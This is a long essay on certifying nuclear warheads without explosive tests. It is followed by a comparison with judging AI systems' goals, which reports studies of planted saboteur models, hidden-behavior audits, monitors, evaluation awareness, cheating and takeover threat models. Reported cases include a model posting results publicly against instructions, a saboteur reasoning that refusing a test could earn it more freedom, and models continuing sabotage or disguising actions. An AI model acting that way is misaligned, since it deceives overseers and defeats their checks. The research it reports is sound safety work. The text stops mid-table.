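Los Alamos and Livermore report on the condition of weapons whose nuclear parts they designed. They also run much of the stewardship program, whose legal purpose is to keep the weapons reliable without underground tests. A lab director who asked for a test would be admitting that the program had failed, and would probably set off an international crisis. If a director wrongly reported that all was well, he or she would probably never find out, since only a nuclear test or a nuclear war would expose the mistake.

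Funding can also give a laboratory a reason to report doubts. A laboratory that reports a gap in its knowledge has a good argument for a new X-ray machine, and one that doubts an old warhead has a good argument for designing a new one. So it is hard to say whether a biased assessment would lean toward confidence or doubt. Miller argued for testing in 1987, when Livermore's work was testing, and for stewardship in 2025, when its work was stewardship. Either new knowledge or loyalty to the laboratory could explain that change.

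Having two design laboratories is the oldest protection against this. When they competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the losing laboratory had a strong reason to look for faults in the winner's design. But Sandia worked with both laboratories, so the nonnuclear parts had no rival designer. That matters less than it would for a primary, because engineers can test those parts fully. Congress has since required NNSA to plan independent reviews of the W93's nonnuclear parts and engineering.

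Rivalry between the laboratories does not help with mistakes that both make. Suppose each would overlook 20 percent of serious faults. If they do so independently, both will miss only 4 percent. But if half of the faults each overlooks are ones neither can detect, because both laboratories' codes leave out the same process, both will miss that 10 percent plus about 1 percent by coincidence, for a total of about 11 percent. Adding a third laboratory whose codes left out the same process could not reduce the total below 10 percent.

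Outside panels have no weapons of their own to defend. JASON's 2007 review of the Reliable Replacement Warhead found that certification was not yet assured, which suggests that such panels can give NNSA unwelcome findings. The law now requires NNSA to seek another JASON assessment of pit aging by 2030. But panels visit only occasionally, rely largely on what the laboratories show them, and can't make NNSA publish their conclusions.

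To protect the directors' candor, Congress has barred anyone, including the President's appointees, from punishing or restraining a director for giving professional views on the stockpile to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. Members of the Nuclear Weapons Council have the same protection. The rule should help a director who has found a problem and fears the reaction, but it does not address problems the director has missed.

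### The case for testing again

John Hopkins and David Sharp, two Los Alamos physicists, argue in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that no amount of review can make up for the missing tests. They accept that stewardship has produced impressive science and that somebody might one day write a code that reliably predicts a weapon's performance, but they question how anyone would know it was reliable. They argue that a code can be trusted only if it has a record of correct predictions made before the results come in. No such record exists for aged and refurbished weapons, and the laboratories cannot build one without nuclear tests. The codes have to match old tests of the same design, but almost all the devices in those tests were new.

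This is hard to answer on its own terms. Miller's best evidence, that designers can now fit a whole category of warheads without much recalibration, still concerns new devices. JASON shared the worry about aged pits in 2019. The better reply is that the testing era did not meet this standard either. Suppose that designers want to be 95 percent confident that a code goes wrong in fewer than one prediction in ten. They need 29 correct predictions in a row, because

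0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05

The United States carried out six tests in 1992. At that rate, this would take about five years, and the predictions would be spread over several types of weapon. A single design usually got fewer than ten tests, and the laboratories seldom tested old units even when they were allowed to.

Hopkins and Sharp also object that the standard of proof has slipped. They say the laboratories once wanted "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" and now accept "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". Miller would dispute their account of the earlier standard, having argued that certification always rested on expert judgment. Their description of the current standard is a little unfair to QMU, which asks designers for positive evidence that each margin exceeds its uncertainty, though only for failure modes that somebody has listed.

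A clean yearly review is stronger evidence that a weapon works if the review is more likely to catch faults. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a weapon type has a serious hidden fault. If the review would catch it 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the review would catch it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. Nobody can measure the catch rate for faults in the nuclear stages without exploding weapons that have passed the review. Thirty clean reviews are not much better evidence than one if they all depend on the same simulation codes, because a fault that the codes cannot reveal will stay hidden every year.

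Hopkins and Sharp argue that someone has to demonstrate that small changes from aging and refurbishment have small effects, as many people expect. Explosions are strongly nonlinear, several changes may act together, and designers often had to optimize older warheads so tightly for size and weight that minor defects can matter a great deal. JASON's 2009 finding on accumulated changes was reassuring, but the panel had no new nuclear tests to go on, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that only a test can show such damage. The objection has most force for a warhead with a small margin, such as the W88, and much less for a bomb with a large one.

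Supporters of the moratorium often point out that no problem since 1992 has required a nuclear test. This argument is limited because tests themselves sometimes revealed problems in the past. The National Academies committee noted that the old failures all appeared within three years of deployment. That is reassuring about weapons left unchanged, but less so about refurbished ones, because their new parts are starting that period again. Hopkins and Sharp also appeal to "unknown unknowns", an argument JASON had already objected to in 2005. But they also cite the uneven record of surveillance, which NNSA could improve without explosive tests.

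Judgment may be the hardest thing to replace, since designers now need more of it and have no nuclear tests to learn it from. Subcritical experiments and laser shots give younger designers some practice, and they can prove people wrong, as the failed ignition campaign did. But they don't give designers practice in judging a complete weapon.

Hopkins and Sharp dismiss two ways around the problem. Factories could rebuild old weapons as new, but in 2019 the country could do this only in very small numbers and had no quick way to test the results. The military could also withdraw any weapon that showed an anomaly, but then what remained in the stockpile would gradually come to depend on which weapons had decayed. The yearly assessment already allows for a milder version of withdrawal, because the commander of Strategic Command has to discuss which other weapons could do the job of a deficient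 one. Having other types available gives some protection as long as they do not share the fault.

They make a convincing case that the laboratories know less about old weapons than they would with explosive tests. Their case for what the country should do is weaker, because they never say how many tests would be enough.

### What one new test could settle

A single test would answer some questions very well. Take the weapon type with a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault, and suppose that this fault would make every unit fail. Suppose also that, if there is no such fault, 2 percent of units fail because of scattered defects. The results of firing one or two units would then change the odds as follows:

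| Result | Chance that every unit is faulty |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 5% |
| One success | 0% |
| One failure | 72% |
| Two failures | 99% |

One success would rule out the shared fault, at least under the conditions of the test, but it would provide almost no evidence about the scattered defects. From that result alone, a statistician could be 95 percent confident only that no more than 95 percent of the units were bad. A failure would be alarming but ambiguous, since there would still be a 28 percent chance that the designers had picked one of the few defective units. They would want a second test at once, and probably a third after trying a repair.

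How much designers would learn from a test also depends on which weapon they fire. A warm, fairly new bomb with a large margin would very likely work, so its success would prove little. They would learn most from an old unit with a small margin, fired in the cold, especially if they had written down the yield they expected. Even then, they would learn about only one type of weapon, and their code might have predicted the yield correctly for the wrong reason, because errors in a code can cancel out.

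The quickest test would be among the least informative. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2022 policy under which the country should be able to explode a stockpile weapon with "limited diagnostics" within 36 months. Such a test would probably measure the yield but reveal little about how the weapon produced it. That is enough to show whether the weapon works, but designers need much more data to correct a code or explain a failure.

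Other countries would learn from testing as well. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that the United States has an advantage because it carried out many more tests than Russia or China and has much better computing tools. If it tested again, they could do the same and catch up. The experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other nations would follow. This doesn't answer the point about aged weapons, but it is a reason to accept the uncertainty.

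### The instruction of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, minutes before meeting China's president, President Trump announced on social media that the United States would "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. He said that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, had received the instruction and would begin immediately. The Energy Department, not the Defense Department, is responsible for explosive nuclear tests.

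*A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that Russia had just claimed tests of a new cruise missile and a new torpedo. Trump might therefore have meant tests of delivery systems, but the United States already conducts those regularly. Officials did not clarify what he meant. Vice President Vance said that the country sometimes has to test the arsenal to make sure it works, and added that "we know that it does work properly". Defense Secretary Hegseth promised to work with the Energy Department and said "we're moving out quickly", without explaining what kind of test he meant. When reporters asked about underground explosions, Trump answered, "You'll find out very soon", according to Fortune (2025). Two days later, Energy Secretary Wright spoke of "noncritical explosions", which sounds like the experiments the laboratories already carry out.

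Officials responsible for the weapons had not called for explosive tests. Williams, now the head of NNSA, told senators in April 2025 that he would not recommend them (Arms Control Association, *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). Three weeks before the instruction, David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programs, testified that there was no current technical need for them (Salem, 2025, *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing*). As of mid-December, the Congressional Research Service could not tell what policy change, if any, would follow.

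The answer was the same in 2026. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who by then commanded US nuclear forces, supported the latest certification and saw no need for tests, and that officials were still working out how to carry out the instruction. Correll's view matters because the commander is one of the four officials who write the yearly assessments.

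On 13 May the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) questioned Wright and Williams. Salem (2026), in *Wright*, reports that Wright said there was no need for explosive testing, but that both acknowledged the President could choose it for other reasons. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes Williams as agreeing with Wright on the technical side but calling the decision "a multi-dimensional problem" whose geopolitical and political sides were for the President to decide.

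Other advocates have given reasons for testing that don't depend on any doubt about the stockpile, so a clean annual assessment can't refute them. In 2020, some argued that a test could help in arms control negotiations with Russia and China. In 2024, a former Trump official wanted tests of new weapons to keep ahead of both countries.

### Accusations of secret tests

What American testing "on an equal basis" would mean depends largely on what other countries are doing. Trump said Pakistan and North Korea had been testing. AIP notes that Russia, China and Pakistan denied any tests that would violate the treaty's norms. The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has carried out experiments with a nuclear yield.

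On 6 February 2026, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, made a more specific accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, warned that the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage" (New Kerala, *US accuses China of yield-producing nuclear test, warns of 'intolerable disadvantage'*, 2026).

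American officials say that China hid the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant seismometers. NNSA explains that less of the shock reaches them when the device is in a chamber, so a large explosion looks like a small one.

China denied the charge, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited a statement by Robert Floyd, head of the test ban treaty's organization, that the organization's monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. But according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, the American officials say a station in the same network picked up the seismic signal. Both statements could be true, because a weak signal from a muffled explosion may look like many other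 things. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish institute, noted in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation, although it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report suggesting that Russia and China may think the treaty allows hydronuclear experiments, very small nuclear explosions that the American zero-yield standard forbids.

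Drell's panel saw little benefit for the American stockpile in tests this small. The United States could therefore test "on an equal basis", matching the tests it accuses China of conducting, without resolving the concerns Hopkins and Sharp raised.

### Readiness, and the position in December 2026

The Congressional Research Service estimates that preparing a test would take 24 to 36 months from the President's decision. If October 2025 counts as the decision, the first explosion would come between late 2027 and late 2028. Environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than equipment does, and the President could waive them by declaring a national emergency. NNSA has not funded test readiness as a separate program since fiscal year 2010. It relies on other work, such as subcritical experiments, to maintain the necessary skills. In 2023 its officials planned to conduct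 three of these experiments a year by the end of the decade, more than twice the average rate since 1997.

By early December 2026, the United States had not exploded a weapon. The administration had neither announced a date for doing so nor publicly withdrawn the instruction. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reported that a 179th country had recently ratified it, but that the American administration's approach had put the major nuclear powers' voluntary moratorium in doubt. President Putin had said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

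Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported on 6 October that the administration was also pushing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. Visits would be unlikely to settle what happened in June 2020, but they could make later accusations easier to check if the visitors were allowed to bring radiation detectors.

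## Trying the same steps on an AI system's goals

An AI developer may need to know what a system would do if it had a real chance to cause great harm, for example by secretly sabotaging safety research. Giving the system that chance as a test could cause the harm, so developers have to predict its behavior from other evidence, as the weapons laboratories do with warheads.

One way to predict how an AI system will act is to ask what it is trying to achieve. A proposed answer is called a goal hypothesis. Suppose developers are considering two. Under the good hypothesis, the system aims to follow its instructions. Under the bad one, it aims to gain power and follows instructions only because disobeying too early would lead its developers to retrain it. Both hypotheses predict the same good conduct in every situation developers can safely build. Their predictions differ only in situations where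 the system could do great harm and succeed.

The straight-line code in the earlier example matched the true curve at two tested points, but one more test farther out would have shown that it was wrong. These two hypotheses, however, agree at every point that anyone can safely test.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a system in situations where it could not cause a catastrophe, then rely on it in situations where it could. If it fails there, they may not get a second attempt.

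Carlsmith does not think such a leap is always hard. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right the first time. A system also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. But several things make the leap harder with AI. People may be unable to judge a system's more complicated work, or to train it to behave as they want. They can't reproduce some situations, and they understand little of what happens inside the system. It may also be deliberately misleading them. More capable systems can do damage in more situations, which leaves fewer safe ones for testing.

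### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose developers think the bad hypothesis has a 5 percent chance of being true. They run a thousand tests that the system would pass under either hypothesis, and it passes them all. The chance is still 5 percent. Passing a test lowers it only if a system with the bad goal would have been more likely to fail.

Now suppose they find a check that a system with the good goal passes 95 percent of the time, and one with the bad goal passes 40 percent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it has the bad goal becomes

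(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percent. If it fails, the chance rises to about 39 percent, so most failures would still be false alarms.

| How often a system with the bad goal passes | Chance of the bad goal after one pass | After passing three independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |

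The last column assumes that the three checks miss a bad goal for unrelated reasons. Running the same check three times would help much less, because a system that evades it once will probably evade it again.

Developers have no solid source for either the 5 percent or the 40 percent. The first would have to come from experience with similar systems, and the second from trying the check on systems that they already know have bad goals. The steps of weapons certification suggest where they might look for such evidence. There is almost no published work comparing the two fields in detail, and the matches are loose:

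| Step for a weapon | Nearest practice for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Surveillance of the stockpile | Monitoring a system in use |
| Simulation codes | Forecasting how a system will behave after training or release |
| Experiments short of a nuclear explosion | Giving a model a bad goal on purpose, or testing it on a harmless substitute |
| X-ray images of an implosion | Reading a model's internal activity |
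| Annual assessment | Safety cases and developers' risk reports |

### Watching systems in use

Unlike nuclear weapons designers, AI developers can watch their systems do their real jobs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited use of it inside the company and monitored what it did. The model took unwanted actions that the tests before release had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it published them on a public website.

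OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model further and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access. This resembles the weapons program's investigation of a significant finding, but OpenAI could rerun the failure to check whether the repair worked.

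AI developers can also take much larger samples than the weapons program. In another study, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from a public collection called WildChat. A sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurs in 0.003 percent of conversations. The weapons program's samples are large enough to reliably find only defects that affect about 10 percent of weapons or more.

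But if none of those conversations gives the model a real chance to do great harm, they include no samples of how it behaves when it has that chance, and another million ordinary conversations would not add any.

### Forecasting behavior

The nearest equivalent of a weapons code may be a method for forecasting a new model's behavior before release, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove the last reply from each and have the new model write another. They then count how often the new replies show various faults.

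OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded its predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behavior would occur. The company also made similar predictions for earlier models in retrospect, and analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in all. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7.

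Hopkins and Sharp wanted this kind of record for weapons codes, and AI developers can add to theirs with every release. The simulated conversations would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehavior that OpenAI found in these releases, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

For ordinary faults like these, developers could even calculate a margin. Suppose that they will tolerate a fault in 30 of every 100,000 replies and predict it in 10. The prediction is a factor of 3 below the limit, and the typical error is a factor of 1.5. Since both are factors, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is

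ln 3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 2.7

Half of the errors were larger than a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the worst could be roughly ten times larger. That would use up the whole margin, even though it looks fairly comfortable.

The method has no such margin for catastrophic behavior. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, so it mostly interpolates.

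In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to extrapolation. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. They tried to predict this misbehavior from the data before training the model on it. They gave 17 models further training on 32 data sets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. They then trained a forecaster on results from the 12 weaker models and used it to predict results for the five strongest, on data sets left out of the forecaster's training.

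The forecaster combines four numbers: how often a given kind of misbehavior had appeared in earlier training runs, an AI auditor's two scores for how consistently and how broadly the data encourages misbehavior, and how often the model already chose the bad answer. Given one case in which training made a behavior worse and one in which it did not, the forecaster rates the first as more likely to get worse about 80 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and leading AI models that only read a sample of the data were right 48 to 65 percent of the time.

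That is real but modest skill at predicting stronger models from weaker ones. The forecaster's average squared error was 0.134, where lower is better. Someone who knew only that 22 percent of the cases turned out badly, and predicted a 22 percent chance for each, would have scored about 0.17.

The four numbers are also rather like the knobs in the old weapons codes, because Chen and colleagues chose the numbers' weights to fit past training runs, without a theory of why some flaws spread. The forecasts concern answers to multiple-choice questions. When the team used the forecasts to clean up training data, the models gave fewer bad answers in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

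Carlsmith would keep the leap to dangerous situations as small as possible by not making a system more capable when it first gets dangerous opportunities. It is easier to predict whether a kind person would steal if given the chance than to predict what they would do if they had also taken a drug that raises intelligence. Designers who refurbish a warhead have a similar reason to change as little as they can.

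### Giving a model a bad goal on purpose

Researchers deliberately make bad systems to learn how often one would pass a check. In an early experiment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a model with a hidden goal and had four teams investigate it blind.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

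On its own, the agent caught only one of the three. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged scores over thousands of transcripts.

One transcript shows how little an action can reveal about a goal. A simulated employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorization. The saboteur refused, as a well-behaved model would have, so an auditor who scored only the refusal would have found nothing wrong. But in its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and noted that if the request was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom later.

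The audit caught all three saboteurs, which is encouraging, but three is a very small sample. It supports 95 percent confidence only that the audit catches more than about 37 percent of such saboteurs, because an audit with a 37 percent catch rate would catch all three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If the catch rate were 37 percent, and harmless models passed 95 percent of the time, a pass would lower the 5 percent chance of a bad goal to about 3.4 percent.

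These saboteurs were also easy to detect, since the researchers had not trained them to hide their sabotage. A planted goal stands in for one that arises by accident, much as the metals in DARHT's mock primaries stand in for plutonium. Physicists know fairly well how those metals differ from plutonium, but nobody has a system that became power-seeking by accident to compare with the planted ones.

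### Harmless substitutes

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and change its surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether GPT-5 and three versions of Claude would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The tests were safe because nothing real was at stake. But they can reveal a bad goal only if the model doesn't recognize the simulation, so the team also studied whether models could tell a test from real use.

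Carlsmith calls a staged opportunity of this kind a "fake rogue option". If such tests worked reliably, they would solve much of the problem, because developers could observe dangerous conduct safely. But Carlsmith does not think people can count on fooling a system smarter than they are.

Another substitute is to test whether good behavior carries over from one harmless setting to another. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a system not to press a button that is always available and would give it more computing power. During training, the system never talks to fans of certain football teams. The developers then introduce it to these groups of fans one at a time and see whether it still leaves the button alone. If it does with several groups, it very likely will with the next, provided it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

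The new groups of fans differ from one another in much the same way as the old ones did, but a first real chance to seize power may not resemble any change the developers could study beforehand. The National Academies committee could at least suggest a formula for how far a warhead is from tested designs, but AI developers have no agreed quantities to put into such a formula.

### Looking inside the model

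Interpretability research tries to show what is happening inside an AI model, as X-rays do for an implosion. A model turns text into large sets of numbers and processes them in many layers, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. If researchers could read a goal in the numbers, they could tell the good hypothesis from the bad one before the system had a chance to do harm.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much the current tools help in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, and succeeded if at least one was right.

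| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a tool that alters internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool did not look inside the models. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models. On harder groups, tools that had helped with the easier groups often made the agent do worse. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might use the same tools better.

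These success rates are not enough to tell how far to trust a clean audit. Every model had a planted behavior, so the tests could not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions. Its advantage largely disappeared with models that had learned it from examples and then had the stronger training against confessing. A bad goal that arose naturally might resemble the planted behavior in either group, or in neither.

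Weapons scientists can also calculate how much metal an X-ray passed through by measuring how much of the X-ray was absorbed. Interpretability researchers have no comparable way to calculate how far a model is from acting on a bad goal, so they could not get a margin even from a clear picture of the model's internals.

### Many checks instead of one margin

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers run about half a dozen largely independent checks, including audits, interpretability and monitoring after release, instead of relying on one decisive measurement. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. If a check raised a warning, developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that this approach largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments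 for safety".

This could work well if the checks are independent. In the earlier example, three checks that each missed 40 percent of bad systems lowered the chance of a bad goal from 5 percent to 0.4 percent. But each new attempt may favor systems that evade the checks. Suppose that after many rounds, systems with the bad goal pass one of the checks 80 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. Passing that check would then lower the chance of a bad goal from 5 percent to 4.2 percent instead of 2.2 percent, and the developers would see the same passing result either way.

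According to the essay, developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three checks might ruin them in a handful of rounds. Carlsmith adds that the damage happens much more slowly if developers use a check only to judge the finished system and never to train it. Under a similar rule, weapons designers cannot validate a code with a nuclear test they used to calibrate it.

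### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Leading AI developers have since adopted the idea in their safety policies.

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest AI equivalent of the annual assessment. The company publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called the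 risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) still called the risk from a new model very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised its estimate to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

These judgments indicate that the risk rose between April and August, but the words have no scale. A reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold, or how close it now is to a level Anthropic would consider unacceptable. A weapons designer who reported that a margin had gone from "very large" to "large" would have to supply the numbers.

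Outside experts have examined some of the reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It also reviewed the section of the February 2026 risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

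Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that AI safety cases rest mostly on developers having found nothing wrong with a system before release. Aircraft are safe, they point out, because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test flights ended without a crash. Hopkins and Sharp made much the same complaint about the weapons laboratories.

The objection is only partly fair to Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) starts with reasons to expect few problems, such as experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates, and then turns to test results. In terms of the 5 percent example, those reasons support a low starting chance, and the test results are meant to lower it further.

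How well the second part works depends on how often a system with a bad goal would pass. Anthropic's August report relies on the claim that current models probably can't misbehave without leaving signs that the company's monitoring would catch. If so, a clean record is strong evidence. But as models get better at hiding misconduct, a clean record becomes weaker evidence, even though it would look the same.

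## Where the comparison with AI fails

The weapons laboratories have not exploded a warhead since 1992, but they can still check their simulation codes against data from hundreds of earlier nuclear tests. No AI developer has a record of how systems act when they have a real chance to seize power, and none could safely collect one. This is probably the most serious difference between the two fields. A few of the other differences make the AI developer's job easier.

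### Safe tests and the decisive case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this missing record to argue against racing to build superhuman AI. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers can test an AI safely only while it has no realistic way to take over.
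2. An AI in that position never faces the choice that matters, so its good conduct doesn't show how it, or a more capable successor, would choose.
3. Researchers could read the AI's internal states, or stage situations that ought to produce the same states as a real opportunity. But to know which states those are, they need a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable.
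4. The first real test of that theory comes when an AI does have the opportunity. If the theory is wrong, nobody survives to correct it.

They compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up or deny him the job. He never has the chance to send the army to intimidate parliament, so the trial can't show whether he would.

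The trial could still be useful if Bob stole from the town, because then nobody should give him the country. Safe tests can likewise rule out some bad systems, but passing them is weak evidence that a system is good.

The weapons record also has a gap, because the laboratories seldom fired old warheads. But an old warhead and a new one of the same design explode by the same process, so the designers only have to work out how much difference aging makes. Livermore's failed ignition campaign is a closer match for the AI problem. Its scientists confidently predicted ignition, which no laboratory had ever achieved, were badly wrong, and then had about ten years to find out why. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers would not have that time.

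They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with space probes. But those engineers had strong theories that predicted what would happen far from Earth, and AI researchers don't have such theories.

### Laws that hold outside the tests

Weapons codes leave out some of the physics, but energy is conserved in every warhead, including those that nobody has tested. Designers can use this law to find mistakes, as they did in Livermore's energy balance problem. AI researchers have no similar quantity that must balance, so a false account of a system's goals can fit everything they have seen without contradicting any known law.

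Good theories can fail in new conditions too, as *A Closer Look at Before and After* illustrates with Newton's mechanics. Newton's formula underestimates kinetic energy by less than 1 percent at a tenth of the speed of light, but by about 69 percent at nine-tenths. Before Einstein, one of the few warnings was that Mercury's orbit turned about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator who has to forbid an interstellar launch because of that discrepancy, despite the theory's many successful predictions.

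The example is a fair warning against trusting a theory far outside its data. But the physicists were in a much better position than AI researchers are. Their theory was so precise that a discrepancy of a hundredth of a degree per century counted as an anomaly. No theory of AI behavior makes predictions precise enough for researchers to notice an error that small.

At present, researchers cannot even use a model's behavior in one test to calculate how it will behave in a slightly different one. The UK AI Security Institute found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. But in another set of tests, which measured whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The first set of tests did not show this difference between the two models.

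To work, a theory would have to predict differences like this one before the tests, and keep doing so for new models, but it would not need to be as exact as physics.

### When the system may know it is being tested

Unlike plutonium, an AI system might react to being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* compares this to the observer effect in physics, where measuring something disturbs it. The comparison understates the problem for AI testing, because physicists can often calculate the size of the disturbance, and it has no tendency to make the results look reassuring.

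AI systems increasingly mention that they may be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

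A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, just as a careful employee might wonder whether every odd email is a security drill and still treat each one as real. The 96 percent figure is also weak evidence that the model can tell tests from real work, because that depends on how often it has the same thought during real work. An observer who saw the thought and started at even odds could be only 52 percent sure that the situation was a test if the model had the thought 90 percent of the time during real work, but 95 percent sure if it had the thought 5 percent of the time.

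A model that correctly concludes it is being tested might not act differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this awareness from invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for invariance and permits awareness.

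The evidence on invariance is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. So a test can make a model look less safe than it is, perhaps because the model misjudges what the testers want.

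A small experiment in November suggested the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
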